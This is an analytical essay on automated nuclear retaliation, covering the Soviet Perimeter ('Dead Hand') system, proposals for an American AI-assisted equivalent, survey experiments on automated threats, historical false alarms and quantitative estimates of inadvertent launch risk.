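Automatic retaliation is a counterattack that launches when preset conditions are met, without a new human decision. A leader who fears a decapitation strike but does not trust local commanders with launch authority could automate part of the decision to retaliate. The closest known example of automatic retaliation is Perimeter, the Soviet system also called Dead Hand, which entered service in 1985. Nearly everything public about how it works comes from a few former Soviet officers and officials, who disagree on whether a person had to approve the launch.

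### Perimeter's reported sequence

*Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009) is the best-known account of Perimeter. It relies heavily on Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who helped develop the system. Perimeter was designed to lie mostly dormant until a high official switched it on in a crisis. It would then monitor seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil.

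If the sensors detected an explosion, Perimeter checked for working links to the war room of the General Staff, the Soviet military's high command. If a link still worked and there were no more signs of attack for some time, probably 15 minutes to an hour, Perimeter shut down, assuming that someone was still alive to order a counterattack. If no link worked, it passed launch authority to whoever was on duty in a deep bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.

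David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the system, calls the activation order a "permission sanction" in a passage in Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon*. He writes that leaders would give the order if they feared an attack was under way, and duty officers would then hurry to hardened concrete globes underground.

The crew's task was to launch command rockets, which were modified SS-17 missiles with a radio transmitter in place of a nuclear warhead. In flight, the rockets would broadcast launch codes to the surviving nuclear missiles. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, notes that missiles in silos could then fire even if their own crews were dead. On this account, the system needs people only to switch it on and to fire the command rockets.

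### Whether people remain in the sequence

The command rockets are the best-documented part. Soviet engineers began developing them in 1974 and flew seven tests between 1979 and 1986, six of them fully successful. Much less is known about the sensors and the logic that connects them to the rockets.

In the early 1990s BDM, an American defence contractor, interviewed former Soviet officials about the system. Varfolomey Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, said that once activated it would launch all missiles automatically when triggered by light, radioactivity and excess air pressure. Vitaly Katayev, a Communist Party adviser on arms policy, agreed that it was operational but said it was not completely automatic. Andrian Danilevich of the General Staff said the Soviets had considered an automatic trigger and rejected it as too dangerous. Viktor Surikov,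 from a missile research institute, contradicted Korobushin's account, saying that engineers had designed an automatic trigger but that Marshal Sergey Akhromeyev had turned it down on Korobushin's own advice.

These men were most likely describing two different systems. Hoffman found that the Soviets had drawn up plans for a fully automatic machine but decided it was crazy and built Perimeter with duty officers instead. Bruce Blair described automatic firing in 1993 but was calling the system semi-automatic by 2007. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, also says that it needs human action to launch. The account with a human crew is therefore better supported, though it rests mostly on what people remembered years later.

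Sources disagree even on the size of the crew. Beudot and Hoffman describe three officers in the bunker, while the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes a single man with a launch button. Whether the crew may refuse to fire matters more than its size. If the officers must fire whenever the system is on, the sensors have detected explosions and the line to Moscow is dead, they are carrying out a decision that somebody else made earlier. They would also have little information besides those same indications.

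Perimeter is in one way safer than giving launch authority to many commanders, because far fewer people can make a mistake. But a mistake by its one crew could launch most of the surviving arsenal.

### Its status now

In 2009 Thompson told ABC News, in *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, that Perimeter was still in place but on lower alert. The commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that it was operational. According to a translation in Russian Defense Policy's *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?*, Viktor Yesin, who was chief of staff of those forces until 1996, said in November 2018 that Perimeter was working and "has been modernized", but he didn't explain what had changed.

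In November 2020 President Vladimir Putin urged officials to keep upgrading Russia's nuclear command systems. The Moscow Times (2020) mentioned Perimeter in its report on the meeting, but the remarks it quoted were about nuclear command in general. In the summer of 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, alluded to the Dead Hand in an online exchange with President Trump. On 1 August Trump said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to new positions. So Perimeter probably still exists in some form, but nobody outside the Russian government can tell whether it is switched on or how much of the original design remains.

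### The American rockets that carried human orders

The United States also put radio transmitters on rockets. In the Emergency Rocket Communications System, which the Air Force operated from 1963 to 1991, a crew loaded a recorded order and launched the rocket, which broadcast it to bomber and missile crews within range. Those crews still had to authenticate the order and carry it out. No sensor could start the process, so the system could not have sent an order if everyone entitled to give one had died, which is the case Perimeter's designers wanted to cover.

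### The argument from commitment

If an enemy's first strike has destroyed a country, its surviving leaders gain nothing by killing millions of people in return. An enemy who expects them to realise this may doubt that they would retaliate. A machine that retaliates automatically would remove that doubt.

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, took the idea of automatic retaliation to its extreme in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He imagined a Doomsday Machine, a device able to destroy all human life and wired to a computer that would set it off if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States. Such a machine would be frightening and its response would be certain, but Kahn rejected it because nobody could control it well enough, and a single failure of deterrence or computer error would kill everyone.

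The economist Thomas Schelling studied less absolute commitments. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, which leaves the other driver to choose between swerving and crashing. Schelling also described "the threat that leaves something to chance", in which a country takes steps that make nuclear war more likely without promising to start one. The other side may back down even though it doubts that anyone would start such a war on purpose.

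A commitment to retaliate automatically deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it. In a game of chicken, a driver who throws out the steering wheel unseen gains nothing and can no longer avoid a crash. The Soviet Union put Perimeter into service in 1985, but the system became an open secret only in 1993, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*. A government that announces such a system must also persuade others that it is real. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, point out that no state would let an enemy inspect the source code, and that if automation made threats more effective, states would have a reason to bluff about having it.

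The trigger must also work when it should and at no other time. Perimeter's reported trigger is fairly robust against false alarms because it requires signs of an actual nuclear explosion as well as a loss of contact. A software fault that showed nonexistent missiles on a screen would meet neither condition. An accidental nuclear detonation or a terrorist's nuclear bomb might meet both if it also cut the lines to Moscow. The system could also fail to retaliate if an attack destroyed the bunker or the command rockets before they were used.

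Finally, the leader must be able to disarm the system, for instance after a ceasefire. This undermines the first condition, because a threat that its maker can cancel is not irrevocable. Perimeter avoids most of this problem by covering only the case in which the leaders are dead. They can turn it off while they are alive, but no enemy can bargain with them after they die. The problem remains for a living leader who uses automation to coerce a rival, because the rival may reasonably expect the leader to turn the system off at the last minute.

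### How a guaranteed reply could calm a leader

Yarynich and Aleksandr Zheleznyakov, two veterans of the Soviet programme who helped build Perimeter, told Thompson that it had a different purpose, to restrain Soviet leaders. A leader who received an alarming but uncertain warning could switch Perimeter on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the warning was true, even if the leadership died. Zheleznyakov said the point was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists".

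A simple calculation shows why this could help. Let *q* be the chance that a reported attack is real, and *r* the chance that the country could still retaliate after waiting for the attack to land. Let *L* be how bad the leader thinks it would be to suffer an attack without replying, and *F* how bad it would be to start a nuclear war over a false alarm. Launching on warning, before the reported missiles arrive, looks better than waiting if

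*q*(1 − *r*)*L* > (1 − *q*)*F*.

Suppose the leader thinks these two outcomes are equally bad. If waiting leaves a 50% chance of being able to retaliate, the leader will prefer to launch once the warning seems more than 67% likely to be true. If waiting leaves a 95% chance, the warning has to seem more than 95% likely.

However, retaliation needs both surviving missiles and an order that reaches them, and Perimeter supplies only the order. Yesin made this point when he said that by the time it works, "we will have little left". If an attack has a 50% chance of destroying the missiles, *r* cannot rise above 50%, however reliable the command rockets are. A leader who relies on silos would therefore still feel pressure to launch early. Missiles that are hard to find, such as those on submarines, reduce this pressure without any automatic trigger, as long as orders can reach them.

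The calming effect also has to outweigh the risk of a malfunction, and leaders would switch the system on in crises, when accidents and misread signals are most dangerous. There is no public evidence that Perimeter ever helped a Soviet leader to wait. The explanation is plausible and fits the reported design, but it comes from people with a reason to present their work as a safety device.

### Experiments on automated threats

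The American political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz have tested whether automation makes a threat more convincing. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In one version, Putin keeps the final decision. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect such an attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order.

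*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes three studies. The first two recruited members of the British public, 800 in September 2023 and about 1,060 in February 2024. For the third, YouGov surveyed 117 members of the UK Parliament in October 2024. The first study told participants outright that either a computer or Putin would make the final decision. The later two left out this statement, which made the difference between the two nuclear threats less stark. Each member of the public saw one of the threats, while the MPs saw both in random order. The table gives the effect of automation, using figures from the preprint and the journal version, *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026).

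| Question | Public, first study | Public, second study | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is Russia to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crosses the line? | 12.3 points higher | Significantly higher | 39.1% against 38.5%, not significant |
| Should Britain cross the line anyway? | 20% strongly opposed, against 10.9% | More opposition, but not significant | About 9 points less support |
| How likely is Russia to use a nuclear weapon by mistake? | More than 13 points higher | Significantly higher | 28.2% against 26.3%, not significant |

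Automation made the public think a nuclear strike was more likely. It made MPs more willing to back down, even though it didn't change how likely they thought a strike was. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have seen the machine as an excuse for backing down that voters would accept. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

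The 12.3-point result is weaker than it appears, because some of the difference may simply reflect participants' understanding of the text. They had just read that a computer would launch automatically if NATO crossed the line when they were asked to estimate the chance of a launch in that case. Between 42% and 47% of the first sample also still supported crossing the line.

The MPs' change in policy preference is more informative, but it is small. A change of nine percentage points among 117 MPs is about ten people, and the average shift was 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. By comparison, opposition to crossing the line rose by 0.39 points when Putin's vague warning became an explicit nuclear threat under his own control, although everyone saw the vague warning first, so the order may have affected this comparison. Making the threat explicit therefore seems to have about twice the effect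 of automating it.

The public's responses can show whether voters might punish a government for standing firm or giving in. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a review of 162 pairs of experiments in which elites and the public nearly always responded in the same direction, though other work has found large gaps between the two groups on nuclear questions. MPs are closer to real decisions, but few would take part in them during a nuclear crisis. None of the participants had classified briefings, calls with allies or weeks of earlier dealings with Putin.

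The scenario also told everyone that the automated system was real and switched on, so the country making the threat did not face its hardest problem, which is convincing the other side of this. A real British government would have to judge whether Russia was bluffing, and automation would probably have less effect if ministers thought it was. The studies are reasonable evidence that an automated threat, if believed, would make some people more cautious. They do not test whether a leader would build such a system, since participants only played the side receiving the threat.

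### The proposal for an American dead hand

In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019) proposed an automated system for the United States. They argued that new weapons were leaving presidents too little time to respond. Soviet bombers had needed hours to reach the United States, and missiles had cut that to 15 to 30 minutes. Lowther and McGiffin quoted a RAND engineer who said a hypersonic cruise missile might leave six minutes.

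They considered three conventional answers. The United States could build forces able to survive a surprise attack, adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming, or place its own fast weapons near its rivals to try to push them into arms control. They saw serious drawbacks in each and offered AI as a fourth option. The president would choose responses in advance, and the system would detect an attack, pick the matching response and direct the forces. They admitted that AI was "no panacea" and said their main concern was not which option the country chose.

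The proposed American system goes further than Perimeter, which is reported to act after nuclear weapons have exploded and the leadership has gone silent. The American system would act on a warning, when the president might still be alive and the missiles might not exist. Perimeter's few if-then rules needed nothing like modern AI, but deciding whether an attack is coming, and what kind, is much harder.

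*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, which the same two writers published in War on the Rocks five years later, gave some of the details. After an election, the new president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warnings faster and remind the president which of the chosen responses best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would order that response itself. The president would switch to automatic mode during a crisis and tell the enemy. Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree on each assessment before the system passed the data on, and it would refer any disagreement to a person.

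The manual mode is the better half of the proposal. Lowther and McGiffin note that presidents don't take part in nuclear command exercises, so a president might face the decision for the first time in a real attack. Rehearsing the choices would help even if the country built no new software.

The automatic mode has weaker support. Using different algorithms protects against error only if they fail for different reasons, and they may all fail together if they were trained on the same records or receive the same faulty sensor data. The closest scenario on a list may also be a poor match for what has happened. A response chosen in advance can fit the event badly, as with the American standing orders of 1968, under which the United States could have retaliated against China for a Soviet attack.

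*Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) criticised the proposal as giving AI control over the launch button. Lowther and McGiffin would dispute this, because in their design a president chooses the responses in advance. In automatic mode, however, the software does decide whether an attack is happening. Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, publicly rejected the proposal within weeks.

Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist on nuclear weapons, gave ChinaTalk a more practical objection. He said automating the decision would add a lot of risk for little benefit, because American commanders expect their crews to follow a valid launch order and the country has planned extensively for losing its leaders. This seems right as long as American submarines can hide, because a president who waits can then still retaliate, and six minutes of warning endangers the president and the silos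 but not the whole deterrent. Lowther and McGiffin object that waiting means accepting many American deaths. But many Americans would also die under their system if deterrence failed, because retaliating faster doesn't stop missiles already in flight.

### Whether any leader would delegate the launch

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no government will let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Political leaders trust their own judgement and would not give up the most important choice of their lives. Authoritarian rulers are even less willing to share power, and in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can authorise a launch. A review of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions. An AI system would also have no data from a nuclear war to train on,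 and opponents could manipulate its inputs. Several governments have pledged to keep humans in control.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less confident that every nuclear power would hold to this. They cite the Dead Hand as a precedent and think automated decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Schwartz and Horowitz likewise expect a country to be most tempted when it fears decapitation or is losing a conventional war.

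Leaders like to keep control of decisions they would be alive to make, so they are very unlikely to let an AI system start a war on its own judgement. This also counts against the automated threat over Estonia, since Putin would have to give up a choice he could still make himself. The argument is much weaker for retaliation after a leader's death, because the leader could no longer make the decision and may see a machine that follows instructions as more dependable than a general who could refuse or seize power. McGuire thinks Russia's system exists for roughly this reason, because its leaders did not trust their people to use the weapons.

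Delegation could also begin after a human has made the first decision. McGuire expects that once nuclear weapons were in use, leaders would delegate many further decisions, perhaps some of them to AI. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, told ChinaTalk that decades from now a president might approve a broad option and leave autonomous weapons to find the individual targets. Approving that option would still count as a human ordering the attack.

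Russia is best placed to automate retaliation because it has already built most of the parts. Soviet leaders appear to have rejected the version without a crew in the early 1980s, despite the tensions of the time, and this is the best historical evidence for the AI Frontiers position. North Korea has a stronger motive, and its law already calls for an automatic strike if its command system is in danger. But many of its missiles travel on trucks, and crews have to drive them out, raise them and prepare them for launch. A North Korean dead hand would therefore probably send orders to people, at least for those missiles.

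A small, poor country's system would also have a less reliable trigger than Perimeter's. Such a country is less able to build a wide network of sensors that can confirm a nuclear explosion, so its system might have to rely mainly on a loss of contact with the capital, which is weak evidence of an attack.

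## How a false warning can become a launch order

A country with a launch-on-warning policy fires before any enemy weapon arrives, whereas Perimeter reportedly waits for signs of a nuclear explosion. The country's leader has to decide from sensor data alone, so a false warning can start a war even without an automatic trigger.

### Where the minutes go

Blair (2020), in *Loose cannons*, gives a timeline for an American response to a Russian attack with intercontinental missiles.

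| Minutes after the Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the heat of the rocket motors |
| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in an attack |
| 4–9 | Officers contact the president and any advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | An officer briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in flight |
| 10–17 | The president decides |
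| 17–20 | The president proves their identity, and the Pentagon sends the order |
| 20–22 | Launch crews check the order and prepare the missiles |
| 22–27 | American land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode |

The president's deadline is set by working backwards from the last row. For the land-based missiles to escape, the president has to choose by about minute 17, which leaves six or seven minutes after a one-minute briefing. The briefing comes before the ground radars can detect anything, so the president may start deliberating with only satellite evidence.

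These figures depend on assumptions about procedure. In *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a thesis for the US Naval Postgraduate School, Marsh (1985) estimated that the president would have 14 to 21 minutes in a similar attack. Marsh assumed that officers would reach the president sooner and that the country could carry out a launch order in three to six minutes, whereas Blair allows almost ten. For missiles from a nearby submarine, Marsh assumed a 12-minute flight and found that waiting for radar to confirm the satellite data would leave the president three minutes at most, and possibly none.

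A president willing to absorb the attack and retaliate with submarines has no such deadline. But Blair quotes General Lee Butler, a former head of US strategic forces, as saying that operational planners never accepted riding out an attack and built a process that pushed the president to launch first. People who play the president in exercises still complain that the process "jams" them into deciding too early.

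The time pressure can cause two opposite mistakes. Winnefeld (2019), in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, warns that a president might launch over a false alarm, or might doubt the warning of a real attack and fail to respond. Winnefeld, a former commander of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), has watched many exercises and thinks the president would very likely be uncertain in those minutes.

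### Which countries keep the option

The United States keeps the option to launch on warning. In 2013, President Obama issued guidance telling the Pentagon to rely on it less but preserve it, and Blair says that guidance was still in force in 2020. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review said the country could launch during an attack but did not depend on doing so.

Russia's published doctrine allows a nuclear launch on warning of an attack. The conditions for using nuclear weapons in a decree that President Putin signed in 2020 include reliable information about a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies. The November 2024 version adds a massed launch of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones that cross the Russian border. The decree permits a nuclear response in these cases but doesn't require one.

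China is moving towards launch on warning. The Pentagon's December 2025 report on the Chinese military says China probably made progress in 2024 on an "early warning counterstrike", which means launching after a warning but before enemy warheads explode. According to the report, China has probably loaded more than 100 missiles into its new silo fields, and its satellites can reportedly detect a launch within 90 seconds and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. In December 2024, Chinese forces fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training site.

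All of this is an American assessment, and the test launches show that China can fire quickly, not that its leaders have decided to act on a warning. But the 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, by China's Academy of Military Sciences, also discussed launching once China had confirmed an enemy launch, and treated this as compatible with China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. That promise would not prevent a mistaken launch, because a government that believes a false warning also believes that the enemy has launched first.

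Britain's whole arsenal and most of France's are on submarines, which have little need to fire quickly. India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel have no publicly known network of early-warning satellites, so they probably cannot launch on warning.

### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed about 1,400 Soviet missiles heading for North America, according to the National Security Archive. Simulated attack data, designed to look real, had entered the live warning computers. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, points out that the attack appeared at all four main command centres, which seemed to rule out a local glitch. Duty officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. By then fighters had taken off, and the president's emergency command aircraft had left without him.

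NORAD's commander later said that nobody could reproduce the exact failure (UPI, 2019). *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes the separate site that NORAD then built for testing software. Mixing tests with operations can also corrupt orders. Blair reports that during one exercise, Strategic Command mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

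In their report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) trace the 1980 failure to the equipment that passed NORAD's results to other headquarters. To check its lines, NORAD constantly sent messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos at random. NORAD had no display of what it was sending, so its own staff saw nothing wrong.

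At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, screens at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. More appeared 18 seconds later. The duty controller sent bomber crews to start their engines, and staff phoned NORAD, which had detected no launches. Officers soon concluded that the data were false because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and screens at different headquarters showed different attacks.

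The Pentagon's duty officer then called a more senior conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Under standing procedures, that call also required the Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare for take-off, and it took off even after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat. Three days later, NORAD reproduced the fault while looking for its cause, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

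One of these alarms nearly reached President Carter. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) covers a night-time call in which Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was told of an incoming attack. According to the memoirs of Robert Gates, a later CIA director, Brzezinski was about to wake Carter when he learned in another call that the warning was false. Accounts disagree on the date, but the hour fits June 1980 much better than November 1979, when the alarm came in the morning.

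On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflected off high clouds for one American missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the satellite command centre, decided after about five minutes that the alarm was probably false, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, and he didn't fully trust the new system. Soviet ground radars could not detect missiles below the horizon, so the lack of a radar detection in the first minutes proved little, and Petrov had to judge the warning before any independent sensor could confirm it or rule it out. Accounts differ on what he told his superiors, but the response seems to have stopped within the warning organisation.

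On 25 January 1995 Russian radar correctly detected a rocket that Norway had launched to study the northern lights. The rocket resembled an American Trident missile fired from a submarine. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the notice never reached the radar crew. This alarm went further than the others. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The alarm ended as the rocket headed away from Russia and Russian satellites showed no launches from American missile fields.

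PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* says that four false alarms probably lasted less than ten minutes each, and that three ended when space-based sensors showed no launch. In 1983, Soviet satellites caused the false alarm, soon after Soviet leaders gained the ability to launch on warning in the early 1980s. China's satellites and procedures are now at a similarly early stage.

### What the count of 1,152 alarms measures

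Writers on accidental war often say that American systems produced 1,152 "moderately serious" false alarms, usually for 1977 to 1984. Marsh printed NORAD's annual figures for the first seven of those years: 43, 70, 78, 149, 186, 218 and 255. These add up to 999, so 1,152 would be correct if there were 153 in 1984.

The description "moderately serious false alarms" is misleading. These figures count missile display conferences, which NORAD called to evaluate possible threats to North America. Such conferences are the first of three levels and involve duty officers. Many dealt with real objects, including Soviet test missiles. Marsh attributes the rise partly to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet tests and new rules on when to hold a conference. The count excludes nearly 18,000 routine conferences over the same seven years.

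If a possible threat remained, NORAD called a threat assessment conference, which brought in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. NORAD called six of these between 1977 and 1983, and Hart and Goldwater describe four. Two followed the 1979 and 1980 computer failures. The third came after a radar misread a falling rocket body, and the fourth after one of four Soviet missiles launched in a training exercise seemed to be on an unusual course. NORAD never called a missile attack conference, the third level, which includes the president.

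Six serious alarms in seven years is therefore a better summary than 1,152 alarms in eight years. Nobody outside the government can say whether the rate has since improved, because NORAD stopped publishing the figures in the mid-1980s. Blair adds that new missiles have produced confusing tracks by changing course in flight. He also says that officers notified Presidents George W. Bush and Obama of ambiguous threats in real time several times, and that no such notifications occurred during the Cold War.

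### Why an accurate sensor can still usually be wrong

The chance that an alarm is true depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded. Let *p* be the chance of an attack that day, *d* the chance that the sensor detects a real attack, and *f* the chance that it gives a false alarm on a day without one. Bayes' rule gives the chance *q* that an alarm is real:

*q* = *dp* / [*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)].

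Take a sensor that detects 99% of attacks and gives one false alarm every 1,000 days. If the chance of an attack that day is one in a million, then

*q* = 0.00000099 / (0.00000099 + 0.001) ≈ 0.1%.

About 999 of every 1,000 alarms would be false, even though the sensor is very accurate. The table adds a second sensor with the same accuracy, whose errors are independent of the first sensor's. The inputs are illustrative, and nobody knows the true daily chance of attack.

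| Chance of attack that day | First sensor alone gives an alarm | Second sensor agrees | Second sensor shows nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 50% | 0.001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 99.9% | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 99.99% | 9% |

The same alarm that a president should almost certainly dismiss in peacetime is probably true on a day when the chance of attack is one in 100. In the earlier calculation about waiting, a leader with a 50% chance of being able to retaliate after an attack preferred to launch once the warning seemed more than 67% likely to be true. A single alarm in a severe crisis would pass that threshold. But the leader may also be wrong about the crisis, and a fearful leader will read the alarm as 91% likely to be real even if the enemy has no intention of attacking.

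In their *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) to a study of inadvertent nuclear war, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler quote Blair's finding that American warning procedure at NORAD once gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, meaning other evidence that an enemy was preparing to attack. Any two of the three could justify a high-confidence warning. In a crisis, intelligence already pointed to an attack, so a false alarm from either satellites or radars could be enough to justify one.

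By the table's numbers, counting a crisis as a second sensor makes sense if the crisis has raised the chance of attack about a thousandfold, from one in a million to one in 1,000. An alarm from one sensor is then about 50% likely to be true, the same as when two sensors agree in peacetime. But NORAD worried that saboteurs might disable its sensors, and in a crisis it would have treated an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack. A broken radar could therefore have made a false satellite alarm look more credible.

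The 50% figure for two sensors in peacetime also assumes that their errors are independent. If whatever causes a false alarm in the first sensor has a one in ten chance of causing one in the second, an attack is only about 1% likely when both sensors report one. In 1979 four command centres showed the same attack because they were all displaying the same simulated data, so three of the four added no evidence. Software that fuses data from several sensors could create a similar problem.

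### Estimates from fault trees

A fault tree starts with a disaster and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, built one for a Russian or American launch in response to a false warning. For each type of false alarm,

launches per year = alarms per year × chance that officers treat the alarm as an attack × chance that the leader then launches.

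The model adds up the results for ordinary false alarms and for nuclear terrorism that looks like an attack by the other country, with separate totals for calm periods and crises. In a crisis, it also counts minor alarms that officers cannot resolve in time. The researchers ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn from ranges, because the true values are unknown.

Their preprint gives the annual probability of an inadvertent launch a mean of 2% and a median of 0.9%, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. If leaders would never believe a warning outside a crisis, the mean falls to 1% and the range becomes 0.001% to 5%. The estimate rules out very little, since a constant annual risk of 2% would give a 64% chance of at least one launch over 50 years, while 0.02% would give only a 1% chance.

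It is more useful for showing how much time matters. The model assumes that the chance of a minor alarm remaining unresolved falls exponentially as more time becomes available:

chance unresolved = *e*^(−*w*/*y*),

where *w* is the time available for a decision and *y* is the average time needed to resolve an alarm. Take the middle value of 3.5 minutes for *y*. With the model's most likely figure of about 20 minutes for an American decision on intercontinental missiles, only 0.3% of alarms remain unresolved. With 3.25 minutes for missiles from a submarine, about 40% do. For Russia the model's most likely decision time in a submarine attack is effectively zero. When the researchers had both countries move their submarines far from each other's coasts, the median risk fell from 0.9% to 0.3%.

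The weakest input is the chance that a leader would launch. Barrett and colleagues had no relevant cases from crises, so they treated every value from 0% to 100% as equally likely, which gives an average of 50%. For calm periods they used one case, Yeltsin's decision in 1995 not to launch, and got an average of 33%. These are standard ways to represent ignorance, but they may greatly overstate how willing leaders are to start a nuclear war on warning data alone. If the true chance in a crisis were 5%, the crisis part of the estimate would be a tenth as large.

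The evidence for the alarm rates is weak too. They come from American records for 1977 to 1983, which the model applies to both countries and to the present. The estimated frequency of crises depends mainly on counting the Cuban missile crisis as one event in 50 years, with an upper limit of three. Barrett and colleagues say that several inputs are probably too high, but that the model also leaves out many possible failures, which would make its total too low. They advise readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to any single number.

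The historical record is little help in choosing between high and low estimates. The model covers systems in place since about 1975, and 37 years had passed without an inadvertent launch. The chance of going that long without one would be 47% if the annual risk were 2%, and still 7% if the annual risk were 7%.

Marsh considered a policy of launching only when satellites and radar both report an attack. Assuming one false alarm per year and independent errors, Marsh calculated that two false alarms would overlap for long enough to matter about once in 19,000 years. If a report from one type of sensor were enough, the president might face the decision to launch about once a year. Barrett and colleagues estimate a much higher risk than Marsh because their model lets officers escalate some alarms during calm periods and assumes that both countries accept weaker evidence in a crisis. Marsh's figure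 also does not hold if one fault can affect both satellites and radar.

Barrett wrote in a 2016 RAND report that the United States did not appear to have a consistent method for assessing this risk. A government with access to classified alarm records could improve on these public models, but would have no better data on how a president behaves when told during a crisis that missiles are coming.

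### Reliable safeguards or luck

Hart and Goldwater judged that the June 1980 false alarms had not brought the United States close to nuclear war, because people recognised the bad data and prevented any irreversible action. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, was less comfortable. In a memo to Carter published by the National Security Archive, he called the situation "very serious" and said his confidence in the computers had weakened further, but he still trusted the human safeguards. He also worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real warning.

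Scott Sagan, who reconstructed the Malmstrom episode, made the best-known case against complacency in *The Limits of Safety*. He tested two theories of accidents against the history of American nuclear forces. High reliability theorists had studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and found that strong leadership, backups, training and learning from mistakes could make accidents very rare. Charles Perrow's normal accidents theory held that accidents are inevitable in systems that are complex and tightly coupled, meaning that a failure in one part spreads quickly to others. Sagan found more support for Perrow's theory. Backups sometimes caused new failures, and organisations hid or reinterpreted their mistakes instead of learning from them.

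Todd La Porte, a leading high reliability researcher, replied in 1994 that Sagan had misrepresented the work he and his colleagues had done. They had described how some organisations achieve unusually good records, he said, and had never claimed that good management could rule out accidents. In *"On the Brink"—Really?* (2017), the French strategist Bruno Tertrais argued more broadly that writers had exaggerated many nuclear close calls, and that the absence of nuclear war owed more to caution and working safeguards than to luck.

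Part of the disagreement is about which alarms count as tests of the safeguards. If all 999 missile display conferences count, and none led to a launch, the chance of failure per alarm is probably below 0.3% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). If only the six threat assessment conferences count, the upper limit is 39%. Duty officers resolved most of the 999 at the first step because they were easy cases, so they are weak evidence of what would happen if a convincing alarm reached the president. Six cases are too few to show that the later safeguards are reliable.

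How the alarms ended is better evidence. In June 1980 the safeguards worked as intended. Satellites and some radars sent data directly to each headquarters, so officers had a source that the faulty chip could not affect, and the outcome is hard to attribute to luck. Petrov's case supports Sagan more, because the decision depended on one officer's judgement when no second sensor could help. A different officer might have accepted the computer's report, although the general staff and the Soviet leader would still have had to agree to a launch.

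The evidence on whether the military learned from false warnings is mixed. The changes after 1980 were sensible. NORAD stopped putting missile counts in its test messages, added error checks and gave its staff a display of outgoing warnings. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers to compare NORAD's warnings with direct sensor data under most conditions before alerting the bombers. But punishing crews for taking longer to check teaches others to hurry. Blair writes that in the two scariest alarms, probably those of 1979 and 1980, crews took eight minutes to cancel the warning instead of the three that the procedure allowed, and were fired on the spot.

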